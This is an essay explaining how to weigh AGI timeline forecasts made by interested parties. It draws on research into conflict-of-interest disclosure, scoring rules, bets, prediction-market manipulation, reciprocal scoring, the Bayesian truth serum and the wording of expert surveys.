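Agreement between people with opposite interests is the most informative. Suppose the fundraiser says "soon" and so does a lobbyist who wants AGI to seem remote. If the lobbyist is as biased toward "later" as the fundraiser is toward "soon", the lobbyist has a 30% chance of saying "soon" when AGI is near and a 2% chance when it isn't, which makes that answer 15 times as likely when AGI is near. If the two judged independently, the reader should raise the probability that AGI is near to 90%. If two independent fundraisers had said "soon", the reader should raise it to only 46%.

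A short timeline can help both a campaigner for a pause and an executive who wants to race a rival state, so if they agree on 2029, they are more like the two fundraisers.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing what an adviser stands to gain can make things worse, so requiring this of forecasters might not help readers discount their forecasts. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or guessers. Advisers examined jars of coins closely, knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for an accurate guess.

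Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high. Only some guessers learned that their adviser would gain from a high guess. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
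|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

When advisers disclosed their interest, their advice was nearly $8 higher than when they gained from accuracy, but guesses were only about $4 further from the advice. Guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it.

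Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

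The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate the jars. A biased adviser's inflated figure was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and sensibly discounting it could make a guess less accurate. Cain's dissertation therefore reports another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest raised the average advice from about $236,000 to $255,000, even though the houses had sold for about $190,000. Guessers discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but still earned over a third less.

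Advisers in that experiment also gave private estimates and could earn money for accurate ones. These estimates averaged about $203,000 with or without disclosure, so advisers with a conflict mostly knew they were exaggerating. The result therefore applies more directly to forecasters who strategically misstate their views than to those who believe their own dates.

FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one direct replication, by Sunita Sah (2019), and rates it successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice about house prices when they had to disclose a conflict of interest. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how much people discounted the advice or how accurate they were, but when she combined her data with the original results, people earned less with disclosure.

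Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that it reduced bias when investors could punish their advisers. Koch and Schmidt found a similar benefit when advisers could build a reputation. In at least one experiment on financial advice, disclosure hurt the adviser and left the client no worse off. But reputation isn't a reliable fix. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude from another coin-jar experiment with reputations that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

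Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable results for disclosure come from unrealistic settings. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers knew the range that contained the true value, and if the investor chose to impose sanctions, the system automatically punished any adviser who went outside that range. Outside the experiment, investors can seldom tell whether bad advice was a lie, an honest mistake or bad luck. Cain helped to design the original experiments and has a stake in defending them, but the objection applies strongly to AGI forecasts, because nobody can show in 2026 that a forecast of 2035 is a lie.

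People may discount too little because a number influences them even when they distrust its source. In an unpublished experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a figure 50% above or below the correct one. Some also read that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Readers of AGI forecasts can write down their own probability before looking at an interested party's date, so that they at least have a record of what they thought beforehand.

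Knight and Chiang's voters seem to have discounted bias better than the guessers did, perhaps because they had read the same newspaper for years. Cain thinks disclosure is likely to help people such as institutional investors, who deal with conflicted advisers often enough to learn how much to discount. Someone who reads one interview with an AI executive, like a home buyer, has had little chance to learn this.

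### Mistakes in discounting

Readers can also discount a forecast too much. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure damaged people's trust in the advisers despite the quality of the advice. A reader who dismisses every forecast from an AI company makes the same mistake whenever the company is right.

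Assuming the wrong direction of bias can do more harm than making no adjustment. Suppose an AI executive tells lawmakers that AGI will come "later". A reader who thinks executives always want AGI to seem close will treat this as a statement against interest and lower their probability that AGI comes soon from 30% to 3%. But the executive may be trying to prevent new regulation, and a late date would help. If the bias toward "later" is as strong as the fundraiser's bias toward "soon", the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.7, and the reader should only go down to 23%.

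Readers can also count the same motive twice. Suppose an executive says that AGI is four years away, and the company's past projects have taken 1.5 times as long as the executive predicted. Correcting for that record gives six years. A reader might then add another three because the executive needs to impress investors. But the executive also needed to impress investors when making those earlier predictions, so the record already reflects that motive. An uplift based on promoters' past forecasts already includes it too. A further adjustment makes sense only if the incentive has grown.

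Readers who discount only their opponents' forecasts can keep disagreeing indefinitely, even if they start with the same probability and hear the same statements. Suppose the fundraiser says "soon" and the lobbyist says "later", and both are equally biased. Their statements have likelihood ratios of 1.4 and about 0.7, which cancel out, so a reader who started at 30% should stay there. A reader who discounts the lobbyist but treats the fundraiser as disinterested will go to 55%, and one who does the opposite will go to 13%.

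People who judge conflicts of interest for a living can have conflicts of their own. Bruton and Sacco point out in *What's It To Me?* that American rules for federally funded research leave disclosed conflicts to officials at the researcher's own institution. That institution may also benefit from the research. Readers of AI forecasts can check themselves for favouritism by asking whether they would discount the same forecast by the same amount if it came from an opponent with as much to gain.

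A forecaster's interest also matters much less when readers can check the argument. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not invent. If an executive says that AGI will arrive by 2035 because AI systems can now complete certain tasks, the reader can look up the test results. How much weight the results deserve depends on how strongly they favour an early date, regardless of who mentioned them. If they were twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2035 as in one where it doesn't, a reader who had put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30% should raise it to 46%.

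The executive's interest still affects which results the reader hears about. Somebody raising money will mention the tests that AI systems passed and may leave out the ones they failed, so the reader has to look for the failures separately. If the reader has already counted the test results, giving the executive's "soon" full weight could count the same evidence twice, because the executive may have based it on those tests.

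## Scores, bets and markets as tests of belief

Readers who discount a forecast for bias have to guess how biased the forecaster is. People who collect forecasts can instead try to prevent the bias with scoring rules, bets and prediction markets, which penalize forecasters for stating dates they don't believe. These methods work best on questions that resolve within months, which makes them less suited to forecasts of AGI.

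### Why honesty gets the best score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better:

Brier score = (outcome − stated probability)²

Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030.

| Stated probability | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't | Average score the forecaster expects |
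|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance does best by stating 30%. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, instead of the square of that difference, the same forecaster would do best by stating 0%.

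Small exaggerations cost very little, however, because the expected loss is the square of the exaggeration. Suppose a survey organiser pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score. Saying 40% instead of 30% costs the forecaster 0.1² × $1,000, or $10 on average. If the forecaster also gains $2 from every percentage point added to the public forecast, perhaps because it brings in donations, the exaggeration earns $20 and is worth it. The most profitable exaggeration is:

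exaggeration = outside reward per unit of probability / (2 × scoring stake)

Here a unit of probability is the whole distance from 0% to 100%, so the outside reward is $200 per unit and the most profitable exaggeration is 200 / 2,000 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If an executive's company gains $1 million from each extra point, the organiser would have to stake $5 billion to limit the exaggeration to one point. Hiding forecasters' names is cheaper, since investors can't reward an executive for a forecast they can't trace.

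### Paying for correct answers

Political scientists have tested how much of a disagreement disappears when people are paid for correct answers. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than opponents do, even when the question is factual. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked people in 2004 and 2008 about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a direction that favoured the respondent's own party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction.

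Payment cut this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues also told an unpaid group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was very important to the research. That group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 among people who got neither payment nor the message. Many partisans had apparently been using factual questions to express opinions, and stopped when they were asked to be accurate.

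John Bullock and colleagues found in the same year that small payments for correct answers cut partisan gaps by more than half, and by about 80% when the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Later experiments mostly found smaller reductions. Across 23 American tests of paying for correct answers, the average reduction was about a third.

Researchers disagree about what the payments change. Some people may knowingly give a false answer to cheer for their side. Others may make a quick guess, such as "my party is in power, so unemployment must be low", which they would examine more carefully if paid. The gap that remains after payment could also consist of sincere beliefs, or of cheering that $2 was too little to stop. Bullock's result suggests that some of it is guesswork by people who have no belief to report.

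Forecasts are a closer match for AI timelines, because nobody can look up the answer. In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to predict inflation over the coming year, once before the 2024 presidential election and once after the change of president. Some received a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on their accuracy. Without a reward for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% after a Republican took office, and Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Rewarding accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%.

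A similar experiment found that paying people for correct predictions had almost no effect on the partisan gap. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that the political scientist Matthew Graham asked over 2,800 Americans to predict economic figures that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer and 0.38 with it, a reduction that could be due to chance. The people who could win money seem to have tried harder, since they took longer and looked up more information, but they reached the same partisan conclusions.

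Rholes and Wabitsch ran the second round of their survey in late March 2025, weeks before Graham's experiment in April and May, so a change in the political climate probably doesn't explain the difference in results. But they offered more money than Graham did and rewarded near misses, which may have given people more reason to drop a wild answer. Paying for accuracy can remove most of a partisan gap or hardly any of it.

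Respondents in these surveys also had little to gain from a partisan answer. A Republican who tells a pollster that inflation will be negative may get some satisfaction from it, but a few dollars can outweigh that. An AI executive or the head of a campaign may have a salary and an organisation that depend on the date they forecast. The experiments are therefore better evidence that accuracy payments work in an anonymous panel such as LEAP than that a prize would change what such people say in public.

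### Why impatient forecasters give early dates

A proper scoring rule can still reward dishonesty if the outcome affects when forecasters receive their scores. Suppose a website asks whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 and scores everybody as soon as the question is settled. Forecasters get their scores in 2028 if AGI arrives then, but they have to wait until the end of 2030 if it doesn't arrive by the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, showed that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards then have an incentive to overstate the chance that the event will happen.

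Let p be the forecaster's true probability that the event will happen by the deadline, and q the probability that it will happen early, which is part of p. Let r be the extra weight on an early score, so that with r = 0.5 an early score matters one and a half times as much as one at the deadline. If the forecaster states a probability G, the expected Brier score, weighted for impatience, has three parts:

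- the event doesn't happen: (1 − p) × G²
- it happens late: (p − q) × (1 − G)²
- it happens early: q × (1 + r) × (1 − G)²

The last two combine, so the forecaster wants to make this total as small as possible:

(1 − p) × G² + (p + qr) × (1 − G)²

The total is smallest where its slope with respect to G is zero:

(1 − p) × G = (p + qr) × (1 − G)

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

With p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, qr is 0.1 and G is 0.4 / 1.1, or about 36%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% therefore does best by reporting 36%, because the penalty for failing to predict an early arrival comes sooner than the penalty for a false alarm, which comes only at the deadline. If the forecaster is perfectly patient (r = 0) or the event can't happen early (q = 0), the formula gives G = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting their actual belief.

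Hoga and Lehmann also proved the result for forecasts of a whole timeline. A forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 30 years has an honest median of 15 years. If the forecaster discounts future rewards by 5% a year and gets a score for the whole distribution when AGI arrives, they do best by reporting a median of about ten years and a 51% chance of AGI within ten years, instead of 33%. The five-year shift comes from impatience alone, since the forecaster in this example isn't seeking money for a company or support for a treaty.

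The same effect can arise without formal scores. A commentator who correctly predicts AGI by 2028 gets recognition by 2028, while one who correctly predicts that it won't arrive before 2045 has to wait until 2045. Correct forecasts of early arrival may also attract more attention than correct forecasts that nothing will happen, which has the same effect in the formula as a larger r.

### Evidence from Metaculus

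Hoga and Lehmann looked for this behavior in data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, mostly for reputation points. They compared 775 fixed-date events, such as election results, with 798 open-date events, which could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting the land route between Russia and Crimea before 2024. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, but the formula for G is the same.

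Forecasts were close to calibrated for fixed-date events but too high for open-date events. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, about 23% of fixed-date events happened, compared with only 17% of open-date ones.

People who like forecasting elections might be better calibrated than people who like forecasting wars. To account for this, Hoga and Lehmann compared fixed-date and open-date forecasts by the same person, for 202 people who had made many of both. They also weighted the forecasts so that the two sets covered similar topics. The gap in calibration remained. Their estimates imply that these forecasters assign a probability of about 70% to fixed-date events that happen 70% of the time, but about 79% to open-date events that happen equally often.

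A cognitive bias could produce the same pattern, since open-date questions usually ask whether something will change, and people might sincerely expect too much change. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations, but they favour impatience because forecasts were too low on a small group of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen. The theory predicts this, and they think a cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse when the wording does.

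This argument counts against a simple habit of giving high numbers, but not against a tendency to expect too much change. Someone with that tendency will overestimate the chance that a government falls and underestimate the chance that it survives.

The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. Under the formula, a belief of 70% becomes a forecast of 79% only if qr is about 0.43. Since q can't exceed 0.7, r must be at least 0.6, which means points now would have to be worth at least 60% more than the same points at the deadline. Half of the forecasts covered periods of 118 days or less. Few people are that impatient about a few months, so either early hits bring other rewards, such as attention, or part of the gap is sincere error. An experiment could settle this by withholding all scores on a random selection of open-date questions until the deadline. The delay would make impatient forecasters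 calibrated, but it wouldn't correct those who expect too much change.

The finding gives readers of AI timelines a reason to suspect that "by 2030" probabilities on forecasting sites are too high, whichever explanation is right. The distortion should be larger for more distant deadlines, and AGI questions often run for decades. But only about 3% of the open-date forecasts in the data concerned AI, and AI forecasters have lately tended to expect too little progress. Hoga and Lehmann also note that impatience can improve accuracy if it offsets another bias.

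One of the four remedies the paper considers is to pay more for later scores to make up for the wait, but the organiser would have to know how impatient each forecaster is. Another is to remove all rewards, but that would also remove the reason to be careful, and forecasters would still gain reputation from early hits. A third is to correct the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing exactly how people distort them.

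Hoga and Lehmann prefer to fix this by asking about a set date and scoring everyone on that date. If the question is "Will AGI exist on 1 January 2031?", someone who answered yes gets no extra credit in 2028, even if AGI arrives that year. Rewording the question doesn't help if the website still scores it early. Asking the same question about 2031, 2036 and 2041 gives a rough version of the whole timeline, but the later dates bring back the problem that few people work hard for a score they will see in 15 years. Scoring forecasters against other people's answers avoids the wait, but it needs carefully chosen questions.

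### Public bets on AI timelines

A bet gives two people who disagree a reason to state what they really believe, and unlike the return on a company's spending on data centres, its payoff can depend only on whether the forecast is right. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If people are still alive on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

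Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not have collected any winnings after the end of the world. This made the bet a loan as well. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the bet made financial sense only if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was at least 35%. If he would have had to pay 5.5% to borrow elsewhere, it made sense even if he was sure that everyone would survive. The bet is therefore much weaker evidence of his probability than it seems, and in either case $100 is a small price for publicity.

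Even people who expect AGI to go well may have reason to refuse a bet on it, because money may be worth less to them after it arrives. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and a sceptic offers an even bet of $1,000. The believer's expected gain is 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200. But if AGI makes everyone so rich that an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much as today, the bet is worth 0.6 × $250 − 0.4 × $1,000, a loss of $250. The believer can then refuse the bet and still think AGI will probably arrive by 2030. The sceptic could solve this by paying in advance, but would have to trust the believer to pay up years later if AGI hasn't arrived.

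Refusals are also weak evidence because the stake may be too small to matter to the forecaster. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Other people added money until the offer reached $500,000, but Musk did not take it up. He was the world's richest man, so he had little to gain by accepting, whatever he believed. Accepting a bet can be weak evidence too, since an executive trying to raise a billion dollars could take a bet of that size expecting to lose and count the loss as advertising.

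People also bet to protect themselves. An illustrator who fears losing work to AI might bet on early AGI as insurance while thinking it unlikely. An AI company employee whose shares would soar if AGI arrived might bet against it for the same reason. To infer someone's beliefs from a bet, a reader has to know what else that person stands to gain or lose from AGI, and the best-informed people usually have the most at stake.

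The two sides of a bet must also agree on how to decide who won. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote detailed rules on the judges and the length of the interviews. These rules make the bet easier to settle, but it covers something narrower than AGI, because a machine could pass and still be unable to do most jobs. A looser bet on "AGI" would be closer to what people care about, but it would probably end in an argument about what the term means.

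Bets work better on nearer and narrower questions. Two people who disagree about AGI in 2035 could bet on whether an AI system will complete a specified office task by the end of next year. The wait is short, money will probably still be worth having, and a judge can check the result. But the bet may not test their disagreement, because both may expect the same progress next year and disagree only about what comes after it.

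### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A share price of 40 cents in effect means a 40% chance. Readers can compare the forecast of someone who has a stake in the answer with a price set by people who lose money when they are wrong, though the price doesn't show what any one trader believes.

Long waits distort these prices. A sceptic who is certain that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2040 can buy a "no" share that will pay $1 in 14 years. If money could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, that share is worth only 58 cents today. Unless the market pays interest, the price of "yes" could stay at 42% and even this sceptic would have no reason to bet against it. "Yes" shares usually pay as soon as the event happens, so their owners may have a shorter wait. Prices can therefore lean toward early dates, much as the forecasts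 on Metaculus do.

Someone promoting a strategy could also move the market price deliberately. Politicians have bet on themselves to make their victory look more likely. Small markets are cheap to manipulate. Many of them use a formula that sets the price from a pool of "yes" and "no" shares. If the pool holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and raising it to 55% takes about $106. That buys 201 "yes" shares, which are worth about $100 if the true chance is 50%, so the manipulator loses only about $5 on average. With a pool 100 times as large, the average loss would be about $500.

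But manipulators may make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to reach a target that the other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on the price, because the other traders allow for it, and uncertainty about the target can even improve accuracy. If a manipulator pushes a share worth 30 cents up to 50, anyone who knows its value can sell at an average profit of 20 cents, which gives traders a reason to become well informed. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that wealthy groups with a political agenda would be good for markets on climate change.

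The newest large experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), had less encouraging results. The researchers placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where most trading then used play money that winners could donate to charity. They raised some prices by five percentage points, lowered others by five and left the rest alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A second experiment, with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, had broadly similar results.

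In an earlier field experiment at racetracks, the effect of large bets on particular horses vanished within about 20 minutes. A horse race is over in minutes and bettors have seen many like it, so they have a fair idea of what the odds should be. On Manifold, traders may have taken the new price as a sign that somebody had new information. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their bets worked partly because a five-point change was small enough to leave the price believable.

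Hanson and Oprea's mechanism works only if some traders know roughly what the price should be and can profit from correcting it. In a market on AGI by 2040, hardly anyone can be confident that the right price is 40% rather than 45%, and a trader who is confident may have to wait until 2040 to be paid. If a campaigner or an investor moved the price by five points, the change could therefore last a long time.

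Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more trading and a matching market on another site. A reader comparing an executive's predicted date with a market can look for those features and use the average price over several months rather than the price on the day somebody quotes it.

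## Wording questions so that forecast and policy come apart

Bets and scoring rules can't reward a forecast about 2045 until 2045. Survey organisers who need an answer sooner can score forecasters against each other. They can also word their questions to show how much a person's preferred policy depends on the date.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for questions that nobody can settle soon, or ever. The organiser recruits people with good records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks both teams the same question. People earn more the closer their answers are to the other team's median. A forecaster who knows only that the other team is capable and trying to be right does best by working out the answer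 and reporting it.

The researchers tested the idea on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes, another for coming closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a third in a random draw. On the main measure, people predicting the superforecasters were about as accurate as people predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the third group. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, people predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than people predicting the outcomes.

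Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this differed slightly from the proposed method. The participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel they knew to be expert, so they had good reason to treat those forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two teams of AI insiders might not trust each other's forecasts as much.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams, about two dozen experienced forecasters in all, to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many lives various policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something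 other than their exact belief.

The paper's model shows why someone might do that. A forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize will report a weighted average:

forecast = (a × own estimate + b × expected forecast of the others) / (a + b)

Here a is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and b is the weight of the prize. If b is three times a, a panelist who believes AGI will arrive in 2045 but expects the other team to say 2035 will report (2045 + 3 × 2035) / 4, or about 2037. Karger and colleagues would prevent this by recruiting people with strong forecasting records, so that panelists don't expect the other team to be biased, but nobody has such a record for AGI dates yet.

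Forecasters also have a reason to leave out anything the other team doesn't know. The proposed remedy is a large team. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team won't help with an AI company's unreleased model, which outsiders have almost no chance of seeing.

People may also settle on an obvious number such as 2030 to save work, and friends on opposite teams can agree on an answer in advance. Hiding who is on which team makes collusion harder.

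### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of respondents they expect to give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is geometric, and respondents earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 100 panelists say whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

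| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 40% | 60% |
| Share predicted by people who answered yes | 40% | 60% |
| Share predicted by people who answered no | 25% | 75% |
| Average predicted share | 30% | 69% |
| Score for this answer | +0.28 | −0.13 |

"Yes" wins, although most people said no, because it was more common than the panel expected. Someone who believes "no" still has a reason to say so, since people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. The sceptics expected only 25% to answer yes, and if they had been right, "no" would have scored about +0.06 and "yes" about −0.12.

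The serum works only if most people answer honestly. If ten sceptics switched to "yes" without changing their predictions, the two answers would tie at 50%, and the score for "yes" would rise from 0.28 to 0.51. A coordinated group can therefore earn higher scores by misreporting its views.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence for them was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Most tests of the serum didn't explain the scoring and just told people that honest answers would earn the most. That claim alone can have a large effect. In one experiment Lehmann describes, people who were asked hypothetically said they would give away 77% of their earnings, but people making the real choice gave 44%. When people heard the claim before the hypothetical question, they said 47%. In another experiment, on voting for a donation, the same claim removed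 only part of the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Professional forecasters might also work out that the claim is true only if everyone else is honest.

Both methods compare answers only with other answers, so, like averaging, they can't correct a bias that everyone shares. Two reciprocal-scoring teams whose forecasts are both five years too early will get the top score if they agree. The scores in the truth serum table would be the same whether AGI arrived in 2034 or 2060. At best, these methods get people to report what they believe, but they don't correct beliefs biased by motivated reasoning.

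Lehmann also notes that the methods assume respondents care only about their payment, not about how anyone uses their answers. So the methods suit an anonymous panel better than an executive or a campaigner who wants to influence a minister.

### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

Answers to a question about other people's answers can easily be misinterpreted. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its expert panel, LEAP, and asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this expected share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

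*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning. The three invented panelists below would all answer 23%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
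|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 0.1 × 86 + 0.9 × 16 = 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 0.23 × 100 + 0.77 × 0 = 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23% |

The answers equal the panelists' probabilities only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right. The best answer also depends on the scoring: LEAP used squared errors, so it was the average of the possible shares. With absolute errors, it would have been the median share, and the same three people should have said 16%, 0% and 5%.

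The institute corrected the wording of its report, but the correction can't show what people had in mind when they answered. At least one panelist later said he had misread the question.

The institute used the odd wording because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers something to score. It could also have asked each panelist for a plain probability of rapid progress. Comparing the two answers would have shown how much each person trusted the panel.

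In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute worded LEAP's AGI question more clearly, asking for a probability and a year. But it still asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. The experts' median of 2050 may therefore be later than the year they expect AGI itself.

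### Asking for a policy at several dates

Conditional questions address the link between forecast and strategy more directly. The organiser first asks respondents when AGI will arrive, then which policy they would favour if they learned it was coming in 2029, 2036, 2046 or 2076.

Suppose a campaigner who forecasts 2031 would want a pause in all four cases. The campaigner's policy was not based on the timeline, so a reader can judge the case for a pause without settling when AGI will come. Another campaigner with the same forecast would want a pause if the date were 2029 or 2036, but would prefer to fund research if it were 2046 or later. Moving the forecast from 2031 to 2046 would mean no longer supporting a pause, so a reader has more reason to check how the second campaigner arrived at 2031.

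Respondents face no penalty for answering insincerely, so a campaigner can claim they would change their policy just to seem open-minded. People may also be bad at predicting what they would want in a situation they don't expect.

The question should say that AGI will arrive in 2029 *unless governments adopt new policies*, because a pause would be pointless if arrival in 2029 were certain.

Asking when AGI will arrive if governments adopt a pause can mislead in another way. Suppose a forecaster thinks progress is equally likely to be fast, with AGI in five years, or slow, with AGI in 20. A pause would add three years in either case. Governments would impose one in 90% of the fast cases, because they would be alarmed, but in only 10% of the slow ones. The forecaster's average waits are then:

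- with a pause: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 23 = 9.5 years
- without a pause: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 years

The pause seems to bring AGI nine years closer, although the forecaster believes it would delay AGI by three years. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts of deaths under a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. They recommend asking people to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same.

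### What the 2026 economic survey left out

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came close to asking the full set of conditional questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants forecast growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They also estimated the economic effects of six policies, both under the AI progress they expected and under rapid progress.

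But the survey asked only once whether people supported each policy, without specifying a scenario, so it can't show whether an economist who opposes a universal basic income would support one if AI progress were rapid. Some participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, but that is a prediction about what governments would do, not what the participants would want.

The results still suggest that forecasts explain only part of people's policy preferences. Economists and the public gave almost the same median forecast for annual growth in 2030, about 2.5%. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The economists even expected the job guarantee to raise the share of adults in the labour force more than any of the other five policies would. Their objections must have come from something else, such as its cost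 or their view of what governments should do.

The economists also disagreed much less about the pace of AI than about its effect on growth. Nearly 80% of the variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how AI would affect growth at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 16.1% may come from people imagining different systems under the same label. Even so, most of the economists' disagreement would probably remain if they agreed on a timeline.

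Asking respondents about their support twice more, once assuming slow progress and once assuming rapid progress, would have completed the test. This would have added 12 short questions to a survey that took eight hours on average.

### Bringing worried and unworried forecasters together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 who were not, mostly superforecasters. The worried group estimated a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics estimated 0.12%.

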